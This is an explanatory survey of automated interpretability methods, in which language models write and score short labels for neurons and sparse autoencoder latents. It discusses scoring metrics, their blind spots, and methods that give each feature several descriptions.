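# The limits of one-sentence descriptions of neural features

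## How a feature gets its label, and three ways the label can fail

Automated interpretability uses one language model to write short descriptions of the internal parts of another. A model can have hundreds of thousands of these parts, and methods that decompose it can produce millions, too many for people to go through by hand. The description is usually a phrase or a single sentence, such as "days of the week" or "legal clauses". Researchers search these labels to find the parts related to a behaviour, adjust those parts to change the behaviour, and use the quality of the labels to compare methods of decomposing models.

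All of this assumes that one sentence can describe what an internal part does. Some researchers think a short label is enough for most parts. Others want several descriptions for each part, or a formal language such as code, and a few doubt that any fixed description will do. Knowing how labels are made and judged makes this disagreement easier to understand.

### Tokens, neurons and latents

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The sentence "Please don't stop the music" might split into six tokens: Please, don, 't, stop, the, music. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal state at that point. Some of the numbers inside a layer are the outputs of individual units called neurons. A neuron's activation is its output on a given token in a given text.

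Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to models having far more concepts to store than neurons. A model therefore represents each concept as a combination of neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many combinations.

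Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here h is the internal state at one token, b is a constant, and the v's are the dictionary's fixed directions. The a's are numbers that depend on the text, and nearly all of them are zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and its a is its activation. Suppose the sum for the token "stop" in the sentence above is 7 times direction 412 plus 3 times direction 9,051. Then latent 412 has activation 7 on that token, latent 9,051 has activation 3, and every other latent has activation 0. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues set out to label in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), fewer than 60 latents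 are active at a time, though the dictionaries can have more than 100,000 entries.

A feature is a quantity inside the network that takes a value on each piece of text. Neurons and latents are both features, and they get their labels in the same way.

### From activations to a sentence

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Later pipelines differ in many details but keep the same four steps.

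Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is most active. The OpenAI team used 50,000 texts and kept the top 20 for each neuron, according to the teaching notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*. A second language model, the explainer, then reads some of these excerpts with the activations marked and writes a label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that each label is based on five excerpts of 64 tokens. The simulator, also a language model, then receives the label and some other text without activations, and predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Finally, the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations and score how well they match.

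Paulo and colleagues illustrate their version with a latent that is active in phrases like "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Their explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal or shift. A scoring model then had to use that description to distinguish other phrases that activate the latent from phrases that don't, such as "frozen pizzas, snacks".

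A feature's label depends a good deal on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, drawn from across the range of activations. When they showed it only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. Drawing from the whole range made some labels too broad to be informative. They also expected their method to describe badly any feature that depends on a stretch of text longer than 32 tokens.

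The results for GPT-2 XL were poor by OpenAI's own measure. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels that scored 0.8 or better on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The first limitation it listed was that the team had asked for short explanations, while a neuron's behaviour might be "impossible to describe succinctly". OpenAI suggested that such a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Longer labels would help in the first case, but it is less clear that they would help in the second.

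The same announcement also gives reasons to blame something other than the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores rose when the team used more capable explainers, and when it had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. According to the paper's author notes, Leo Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad. High scores did not guarantee accurate labels either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 labels from the top-scoring group and found that they missed half of the activations.

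The pipeline has since become cheaper, and it is now mostly used on latents rather than neurons. Feldhus and Kopf list explainers from several families, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Llama 3.1 70B, and explained models with up to 9 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents costs $200. Researchers also search more extensively for a good label. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by generating 25 candidate labels for each and keeping the one that scored best. Their labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the machine-generated labels, because they were selected using the same kind of score.

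### What the scores keep and what they drop

The original score is the Pearson correlation between real activations a and predicted activations p, taken over all the tokens of the test excerpts at once:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

In the formula for r, a bar marks an average. The correlation r is 1 when the predicted and actual activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Chen (2026) explains in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves r unchanged. The correlation therefore reflects only the relative sizes of activations. The 0-to-10 scale makes even these less precise, which Feldhus and Kopf count against the method.

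Simulation is also expensive, because the simulator has to give a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed cheaper tests in which the scoring model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads the label and a whole excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With Llama 70B as the scoring model, Paulo and colleagues estimated that 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheaper way of running simulation. Researchers commonly report the results as balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of positive and negative cases judged correctly, so that guessing gives 0.5.

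Detection discards both the position and the strength of an activation, while fuzzing discards only the strength. In an invented example, a feature is active on ten of 100 tokens, at strength 2 on five of them and strength 10 on the other five. A label picks out exactly those ten tokens but doesn't mention strength, so the simulator predicts 1 on each of the ten and 0 elsewhere. Detection and fuzzing would give this label full marks. The correlation between the predictions and the actual activations is 54/66, or 0.82, and its square, 0.67, is the share of the variation in the activations that the label accounts for. The remaining third comes from the difference between strengths 2 and 10. If the feature means different things at those two strengths, detection and fuzzing scores cannot show it.

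Paulo and colleagues made this trade on purpose. Latents are inactive on almost all text, so predicting a latent's average strength whenever it is on should already capture most of the variation. On their view, a label is a classifier that should separate the texts where the latent is active from those where it isn't. This is reasonable for a latent that is active on one token in ten thousand. The argument is much weaker for a feature that is active on a third of all tokens, because knowing when the feature is on captures much less of the variation.

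Yes-or-no tests can still give some information about activation strength if the researcher first sorts the excerpts by strength. The research group EleutherAI drew test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range and found that labels did worse on weak activations than on strong ones. This result doesn't show whether the weak activations mean something different or are just noise.

A label can also be treated as a classifier and judged by its precision, the share of predicted activations that really occur, and its recall, the share of real activations that it predicts. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has perfect precision but low recall. EleutherAI argued that correlation scoring is too lenient on the broad label, since a simulator could mark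 every "stop" and still score well. This seems at odds with *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), where correlation detected overly broad concepts in more than 99 percent of trials, and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, detected them in about half. The two findings can both be right, because an overly broad label lowers the correlation only if the test text includes cases where the label wrongly predicts activation. The OpenAI score used five top excerpts and five random ones, according to Huang and colleagues, and ten excerpts will rarely include a "stop" in the wrong context.

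The choice of test text can also hand out credit that no label has earned. Chen splits the pooled correlation into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w measures agreement about tokens within an excerpt, r_b measures agreement about the average level of whole excerpts, and η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts (η̂² is the same for the predictions). When half the excerpts come from the top of the range and half are random, much of the variation lies between excerpts. Chen took 400 neurons from the OpenAI release, where the top excerpts come first in each file, and tried a rule that predicts activity on the first five excerpts without using the label. It scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so its score is a little inflated, but a correlation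 of 0.2 on such a test can evidently arise without any knowledge of which words activate the neuron.

Fuzzing has a similar weakness. On Neuronpedia, a public website of features with their labels and scores, most activating excerpts have the peak activation on the middle token. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule "yes if the middle token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the labels, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and the rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880 if the marks on the negative examples were placed at random. There is no sign that the scoring models used the pattern, though few test items could have shown it. The labels do carry information, since one scoring model reached 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among features, on natural text cut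 at random points.

Small differences between scores are not very reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied one part of the pipeline at a time on two models. On the smaller model, the random choice of activating examples accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. Rewording a label without changing its meaning made little difference to simulation scores but did shift fuzzing scores.

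### How much of the error belongs to the sentence

Choi and colleagues treat a simulator as a function that takes a label and a text and returns a predicted activation. So a label, once read, determines a prediction for every token of every possible text. Different sentences produce different patterns of predictions, and a cap on length limits which patterns are possible. The expressiveness limit for a feature is the error that remains when a competent reader uses the best sentence of the allowed length.

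The definition has to include a competent reader. If writer and reader could agree on a private code, "blue teapot" could stand for any pattern, and no feature would be hard to describe. So the reader here takes words in their ordinary sense, knows the language and the relevant facts, and makes no mistakes. The OpenAI team worried about something close to a private code. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team checked for it by confirming that people also preferred the labels that scored well.

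Let E(L, R) be the error, 1 minus the score, when reader R works from label L. Write L for the label the explainer produced, L* for the best sentence of the allowed length, S for the simulator and R for the competent reader. The error that a researcher observes is then

E(L, S) = E(L*, R) + [E(L, R) − E(L*, R)] + [E(L, S) − E(L, R)]

The term E(L*, R) is the expressiveness limit, meaning what no sentence of that length can convey. The difference between E(L, R) and E(L*, R) is what the explainer failed to find. The remainder comes from the simulator misreading the label. It can be negative, because a simulator may guess beyond what a vague label says and happen to be right. This split is specific to this report and is not an established measure.

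These numbers, also invented, show why the split is needed. Let 100 tokens stand for a large test set in the same proportions. A feature is active on ten of them, always at the same strength. The simulator predicts activity on five of those ten and on no other tokens. The correlation is 450/√(5 · 95 · 10 · 90), or 0.69, and the error is 0.31.

The feature may be active on "stop" after "don't" and after "won't", five times each, while the explainer wrote only "the word stop after don't". The whole error is then the explainer's, because two more words would have completed the label. Or the explainer may have written the complete label, and the whole error arose because the simulator, a small model, missed the part about "won't". A third possibility is that the feature is active on "stop" after "don't" and otherwise on scattered tokens with nothing in common, such as a semicolon in a recipe,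 the second syllable of "Lisbon", and a 4 in a bus timetable, with more turning up as the search continues. In that case, the explainer found the best available sentence and the simulator read it correctly, but the error of 0.31 remains because the sentence covers only the "stop" half of the feature's activity.

| Case | Best sentence, competent reader | Explainer's label, competent reader | Explainer's label, simulator |
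|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer missed "won't" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Simulator overlooked "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Half the activations follow no pattern | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A mixture of all three | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

In the last row's hypothetical case, the best sentence covers eight of the ten activations, the explainer's label covers six, and the simulator identifies five. Someone running the pipeline sees only the right-hand column. Since the predictions are the same in every row, detection, fuzzing and any other score computed from them would also be the same.

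Changing one component at a time can help show which one failed. To test the explainer, a researcher can try other labels on the same feature with the same simulator. Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels for one neuron, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The highest-scoring label was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Someone who had tried only "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, might have concluded that the neuron could not be described. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The full expression is only three words, so the label could have been accurate and still short.

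Scoring the same labels with a different simulator tests whether the first one misread them. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B, while the two models gave similar results on detection and fuzzing. A low correlation can therefore come partly from the simulator's trouble predicting a number for each token, which detection and fuzzing don't require because they ask for yes-or-no answers.

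The limit itself is harder to measure. Researchers can know it in artificial cases, such as the "neuron puzzles" that Bills and colleagues built. These are made-up neurons with a known correct description, so any failure must come from the explainer or the simulator. For a real feature, researchers can only put an upper bound on the error at the limit. If a sentence scores 0.86, that error is at most 0.14, at least if the simulator read the sentence in its ordinary sense. A score of 0.04 doesn't show that the limit is poor, because a better sentence may exist and nobody can try them all.

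Counting shows that some possible features cannot be described exactly in one short sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are at most 50,000²⁰, or about 2³¹², sequences of twenty words. A feature that is arbitrarily on or off for each of 1,000 words could follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so nearly all such features have no exact twenty-word description. Features in trained networks are not random, though, and how closely they resemble these arbitrary patterns has to be measured.

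## The view that a short label is enough for most features

The way sparse autoencoders are trained gives some reason to expect their latents to be simpler than arbitrary patterns. Suppose a neuron is active on both recipes and legal clauses. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 dictionary entries has room for a separate direction for each. If it used one latent for both, it would add the same direction to its reconstruction in both cases, and the result would be wrong in at least one of them. Training penalises such errors and limits how many latents can be active at once, so it should favour latents that each stand for one recurring thing, which a short label should be enough to describe.

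People who hold this view can attribute a poor label to an explainer that missed the pattern or read the wrong excerpts, or to a bad dictionary, rather than to the one-sentence format. They can also argue that researchers mostly use labels to find features, and that a label can serve this purpose without predicting every activation. Paulo and colleagues come close to this view. They believe shorter labels are generally more useful, and they expect low scores to reveal features that have no simple description.

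The weakness in this view is that the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. A feature can help with that without matching anything people have a word for.

### Latents score better than neurons

If dictionaries separate the concepts that neurons mix, the same explainer should describe latents better than neurons. Paulo and colleagues tested this with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, scoring each label on 100 excerpts where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. To make the neurons sparser, they treated only the 32 most active neurons on each token as active. The pipeline can label millions of latents, but these scores come from samples of a few hundred latents.

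| Features labelled | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Latents scored much higher than neurons, and the larger Gemma dictionary scored slightly higher than the smaller one, which fits the idea that more entries mean less mixing. But the larger dictionary's median detection score of 0.74 still leaves room for many errors. A label would get that score if it matched only 50 of the 100 active excerpts and wrongly matched 2 of the 100 inactive ones. A quarter of the dictionary's latents scored 0.63 or less.

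### How far better explainers and excerpts help

Choi and colleagues give the best evidence that weak explainers cause poor labels. They trained a simulator on labels and real activations from about 2,000 neurons. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of another 2,000 neurons, used the simulator to pick the best, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write labels like those.

The average score of the best of k labels rose quickly over the first few attempts and then flattened towards a ceiling. The untrained explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's score with 50, and its estimated ceiling was lower. So a plateau in one explainer's scores is not the limit of what short labels can express, since a better explainer went past it with labels of the same kind.

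The machine-written labels averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator but 0.38 with an untrained Llama 70B model as simulator, compared with 0.34 for the human labels. Choi and colleagues warn that training may have given the simulator something like a private code. But a simulator that is only prompted is also less skilled, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from each cause. The test also used the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly plus five random ones, so the scores are little evidence of how well the labels describe weaker activations.

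An explainer can also miss a good short label because the excerpts it sees were badly chosen. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for which the strongest excerpts produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole activation range added "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest excerpts worked better. They produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while excerpts from the whole range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Neither way of choosing excerpts found the better label for both latents.

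Gains from better explainers seem to level off. Median fuzzing scores were 0.70 for labels from Llama 8B, 0.76 for Llama 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.75 for labels that people wrote for 100 features. Showing the explainer 40 excerpts instead of ten raised the score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 excerpts did no better. In simulation scoring, however, human labels reached 0.36, compared with about 0.30 for the two larger models. Explainers may therefore still be missing something that fuzzing is too coarse to detect.

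### Labels from the direction alone

An explainer that reads excerpts can only describe what the excerpts have in common. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, removed the excerpts and trained a model to describe a latent from its direction in the dictionary. They gave Gemma 3 27B a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:" and changed its internal state at the last four tokens of the prompt:

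h′ = h + 0.2 · n · v

Here h is the internal state at layer 16, v is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the internal states at those four positions. The model then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. Meng and colleagues trained the layers after layer 16 on 48,000 latents with labels from Neuronpedia.

They tested the trained model on latents it had not seen, and a judge model compared the new labels with the Neuronpedia ones. The labels agreed for 52.3 percent of 1,000 latents that met the quality standard for the training data, and for 56.1 percent of 1,000 that met a stricter standard. Without the training, agreement was below 2 percent on both sets. Agreement reached 80.5 percent on a third set, which contained 200 latents from the start of the dictionary, the part its training method favours.

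This is decent evidence that a direction carries something a few words can name. Some of the new labels also look better than the old ones. For a latent whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's was "forever". But the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the reference label, or closely associated with it, and agreement with a reference label doesn't test whether either label predicts activations. Meng and colleagues had also removed latents with poor labels beforehand, so the percentages don't measure how many latents a short label fits.

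Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once, each at half strength. Combining the latents for "love and enthusiasm" and for coffee produced "love of coffee", and combining those for rivers and overflowing produced "river overflow". If this were typical, short labels could be building blocks, and several simple latents active together could express the complexity of a text. However, the paper shows only selected examples of what the trained model writes when two directions are added to its state. These don't establish what the original model does when both latents are active on a real text.

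Subtracting a direction instead of adding it changed the label but didn't produce an opposite. "Lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan", although the two latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model tracks how meaning varies with the sign of a direction. It could also mean that the model names the general topic regardless of the direction's sign, which would be worrying for a method meant to produce precise labels. Latents in a standard autoencoder never take negative values, so there are no activations to check the reversed labels against.

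### How many latents have a pattern to describe

The view is about most features, so the relevant evidence is a random sample. Before filtering their data, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from layer 31 of the same Gemma model. For 155 of them, or 77.5 percent, the strongest excerpts had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

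The 22 inaccurate labels support the view that explainers are at fault, because in those cases the explainer misdescribed a real pattern. The 155 latents without a pattern are a much bigger problem, because a better explainer won't help if its excerpts have nothing in common.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, ran a larger census. They sampled 1,000 latents from each of several dictionaries of 65,536 entries, all trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A judge model read ten strongly activating contexts per latent, each from a different document, and sorted the latent into one of three levels:

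- no common rule, if nothing reusable covered at least six of the ten contexts;
- a surface rule, if an exact word, fixed phrase, punctuation mark or similar form explained at least eight;
- a semantic concept, if one meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six and no surface rule was sufficient.

In an ordinary dictionary, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2 percent of latents had a semantic concept. The other 82.8 percent includes both latents with a surface rule and latents with no common rule, so 17.2 percent is not the share of latents that a short label can describe. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "forever" falls in the 82.8 percent, even though one word is enough to label it.

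The census also used a lenient test. A latent could pass with four of its ten contexts unexplained. Wang and colleagues used only strong activations, so a latent could pass even if its weaker activations followed another pattern or none. A latent could therefore count as having a semantic concept on this test without having an accurate label.

The census supports the claim that some dictionaries are easier to describe than others. Wang and colleagues trained another autoencoder on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, using the same text and the same number of entries. The share of latents with a semantic concept doubled to 34.8 percent, though the other 65.2 percent still failed the test. Averaging probably reduces the benefit of using latents for individual words and formatting. But each of these latents has one value for a whole passage, so it can't replace a token-level latent for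 studying what the model computes at a particular word.

Some latents that look patternless may still have a short label that describes their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B with no simple description of the text that activates it and a detection score of 0.6. When they increased its activation, the model produced words associated with reputation. Across the latents they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. A label such as "promotes words about reputation" is short and useful for steering, but it doesn't describe which texts activate the latent.

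### The label as an index entry

A neuron label can be useful without being a full description, just as an index entry for "whales" is useful even if the page also covers other subjects. Choi and colleagues use labels in much the same way. Their labels cost about five cents per neuron, and people can use them to search for neurons by meaning, group them, and edit a group to change the model's behaviour. Someone who finds a neuron through its label can then read the excerpts, so it matters less that the label omits activation strength or rare contexts.

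Paulo and colleagues used a similar idea to build a score that takes little compute. A small model converts the label and the excerpts into vectors and ranks the excerpts by how close they are to the label. The score is the chance that an active excerpt ranks above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was about 0.68. This tests the index only indirectly, because it measures how well a label can be used to find texts, whereas a researcher starts with a concept and looks for a feature. The score also depends on a small model that compares texts in a simple way. For one latent, a label about logical operators and conjunctions let a simulator pick out the word "plus" and score 0.73. The same label had a ranking score of 0.43, since sentences containing "plus" don't resemble a description of conjunctions.

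An index can also fail because too many entries look alike. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of labels can't distinguish a feature from others with similar directions. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that are also active on text unrelated to the Bible, and a search by label would miss that connection. A researcher can dismiss a wrong search result after a minute of reading, but may not notice a feature that never appears in the results. The index argument is therefore good for exploration but much weaker for claiming that a model has no feature for something. Editing also requires more information than exploration, since Choi and colleagues found that steering benefits from knowing the related contexts in which a feature is not active.

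### What would refute the view

The view that a short label is enough for most features allows for exceptions, such as dense latents. It would be refuted if the error stayed the same as explainers improved but fell when descriptions were allowed more structure. That would mean the explainers had already found roughly the best short sentence, and that the remaining error came from limiting the description to one.

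The levelling-off in Paulo and colleagues' scores could be the first half of this result. They told their explainer to keep labels concise and not list alternatives, and under those instructions a larger model made little difference to the scores. But scores would also level off if the scoring model misread good labels, or if the remaining unexplained activations followed no pattern.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to keep the latents, excerpts and scoring model the same while letting the description state several conditions or different meanings at different activation strengths. They would also need to choose the latents at random, and to test on new text because a longer description can repeat more details from the excerpts used to write it. PRISM, which gives a feature several descriptions, and semantic regexes, a formal notation for describing features, make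 such comparisons possible.

If the error fell, the short label would be inadequate for those latents. If it did not fall, the label's shortness would not be the cause of the error, but this would not show that a short label is enough. For a latent whose strongest excerpts have nothing in common, a short label may be as good as any other description and still tell a researcher almost nothing.

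## The view that a feature needs several descriptions

A neuron that is active on both recipes and legal clauses is hard to label in one phrase. "Instructions and rules" covers both, but it also covers board games and school timetables, where the neuron may be inactive. "Legal clauses" is more precise but misses the recipes. Two labels would avoid both problems. Researchers who think a feature needs several descriptions believe that ordinary language can describe each of its triggers well enough, and that labels go wrong because they combine unrelated triggers in one phrase.

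Supporters of the short label can point out that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem with neurons, but latents may be mixtures too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom cite work that breaks latents down into "meta-latents", which they take as a sign that latents are polysemantic.

A single sentence can also list several triggers, and "recipes or legal clauses" would describe the neuron above. But in practice, an explainer that reads all the excerpts together looks for what they share, and Paulo and colleagues told theirs not to list alternatives. So the disagreement is partly about length and partly about whether the explainer should separate the triggers before writing.

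### Grouping the texts before describing them

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts before describing them. They run 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. They then sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent, spread evenly across that range. Another model turns each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short phrase describing them.

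A neuron in GPT-2 XL was on OpenAI's list of possibly monosemantic neurons. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. If these descriptions are accurate, OpenAI's interpretation of the neuron was much too simple.

However, the grouping step has a weakness because the vectors represent whole excerpts, while the feature may respond to a single word. A neuron that is active on the word "a" could have its excerpts sorted into cooking, sport, law, travel and software, and would get five descriptions of subjects that have nothing to do with it. Two different triggers that occur in similar texts could also end up in the same group. Gemini is also instructed to find overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts, which adds to the problem.

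Some of the resulting descriptions are as mixed as the labels they were meant to replace. One group's description is "Food, tools/devices, and cosmetics/accessories", and another's is "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances". Either five groups were too few for these neurons or the texts within a group had little in common.

Kopf and colleagues also had a co-author label the five groups for each of six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions. For one neuron, both the co-author's labels and Gemini's descriptions included special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author's also included "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini's had "recollection" and "personal experiences". The co-author's ratings of how mixed each feature was correlated highly with a score computed from the similarity of Gemini's five phrases. This is only a first check, because it covered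 six features and the only rater had helped build the method.

### Splitting the explanation instead

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of describing a neuron among several language model "agents", each with its own instructions. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes long explanations that keep every plausible cue. It then splits these into sentences that each state one condition. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group the sentences by meaning. Finally, GPT-4o revises the most central sentence of each group for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round, and a simulator scores how well each version predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

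This method therefore divides up the explainer's descriptions of the neuron, not the neuron's activations. If GPT-4o describes the same trigger in two sufficiently different ways, NeuronScope will count it as two triggers.

Liu and colleagues give a full example for a neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The initial explanations cover words such as "calculate" and "compute", the beginnings of comments and lines of code, and faulty code. The final six descriptions cover isolated symbols such as "#", plus signs in records of code changes, "#" at the start of Python comments, faulty code, unfinished code, and the first character of a comment line. Three of the six overlap on comments and the "#" sign, and none of them covers calculation, although the first explanation was entirely about it. The splitting was supposed to prevent the loss of triggers like this one.

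Revision improved the scores. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation rose from 0.517 to 0.619, and the gains in other layers and models were roughly 0.05 to 0.10. But both versions have several descriptions per neuron, so the comparison tests revision, not whether several descriptions work better than one. Liu and colleagues print some of their descriptions beside single labels made with Choi and colleagues' method, but without scores. They also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be more mixed than a random sample.

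The revision step can make descriptions too specific. One neuron's single label was about words that join things in a series or combination, while one of its NeuronScope descriptions was about "combo" referring to the pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items in a video game. That detail probably comes from a few excerpts, and the description would be of little help on other text.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address the same risk through testing in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They write each explanation as a set of components and revise it step by step in a tree-based search. To test it, they look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Such near misses matter more when a description has several parts. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", "the bus stop was empty"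 would be a near miss. Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the tree search improved the explanations, and that the harder test exposed biases in existing methods.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A feature can also need separate descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither fact alone explains the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

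Their cheapest way of finding the effect needs no text at all. They take the feature's direction v and compute

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here LayerNorm rescales the model's final internal state, and W is the matrix that turns this state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest and lowest entries of w show which tokens the feature pushes up or down. An explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. A slower method fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change the most. This measures a real change in the model's output, including the effect of later layers on the direction, which the matrix calculation ignores.

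Gur-Arieh and colleagues then test causes and effects separately. For causes, Gemini uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the feature activates more on average for the first five. For effects, a judge model reads the description and three sets of text, one written while the feature was amplified and two written while other features were amplified. The description passes if the judge picks the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

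For latents from one set of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, descriptions of the activating text passed the effects test 49 percent of the time, and descriptions from the matrix calculation passed it 57 percent of the time. Combining both kinds of information improved on the best single source by 6 to 10 percentage points in both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23, the effect was a more general version of the cause, and in another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example. The last 13 had no clear connection. Because the sample included only descriptions that passed both tests, we can't use it to estimate how often a latent in the whole dictionary needs both descriptions.

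This problem is probably common among existing labels. In the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a team checked the labels of the first 50 latents in a Gemma 2 dictionary by hand and judged 38 percent of them bad. Some of the bad labels described the input when the latent's role was to predict the output.

A feature can also be described by its effects when nobody has found text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens these latents promote or suppress. In the dictionaries trained on the model's main internal state, 62 percent of these latents became active on at least one prompt. But most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so they are weak evidence of what the latents do in ordinary text.

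These results show that the explainer needs both kinds of information, but they don't prove that one sentence is too short to include them. "Promotes 'war' in texts about business competition" is one sentence and covers both kinds. One finding goes a bit further. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model merge the separate descriptions into a single summary, the summary did consistently worse than the descriptions placed one after another. The summary was based on the same information, so the merging lost some of it, though a better summariser might have kept it.

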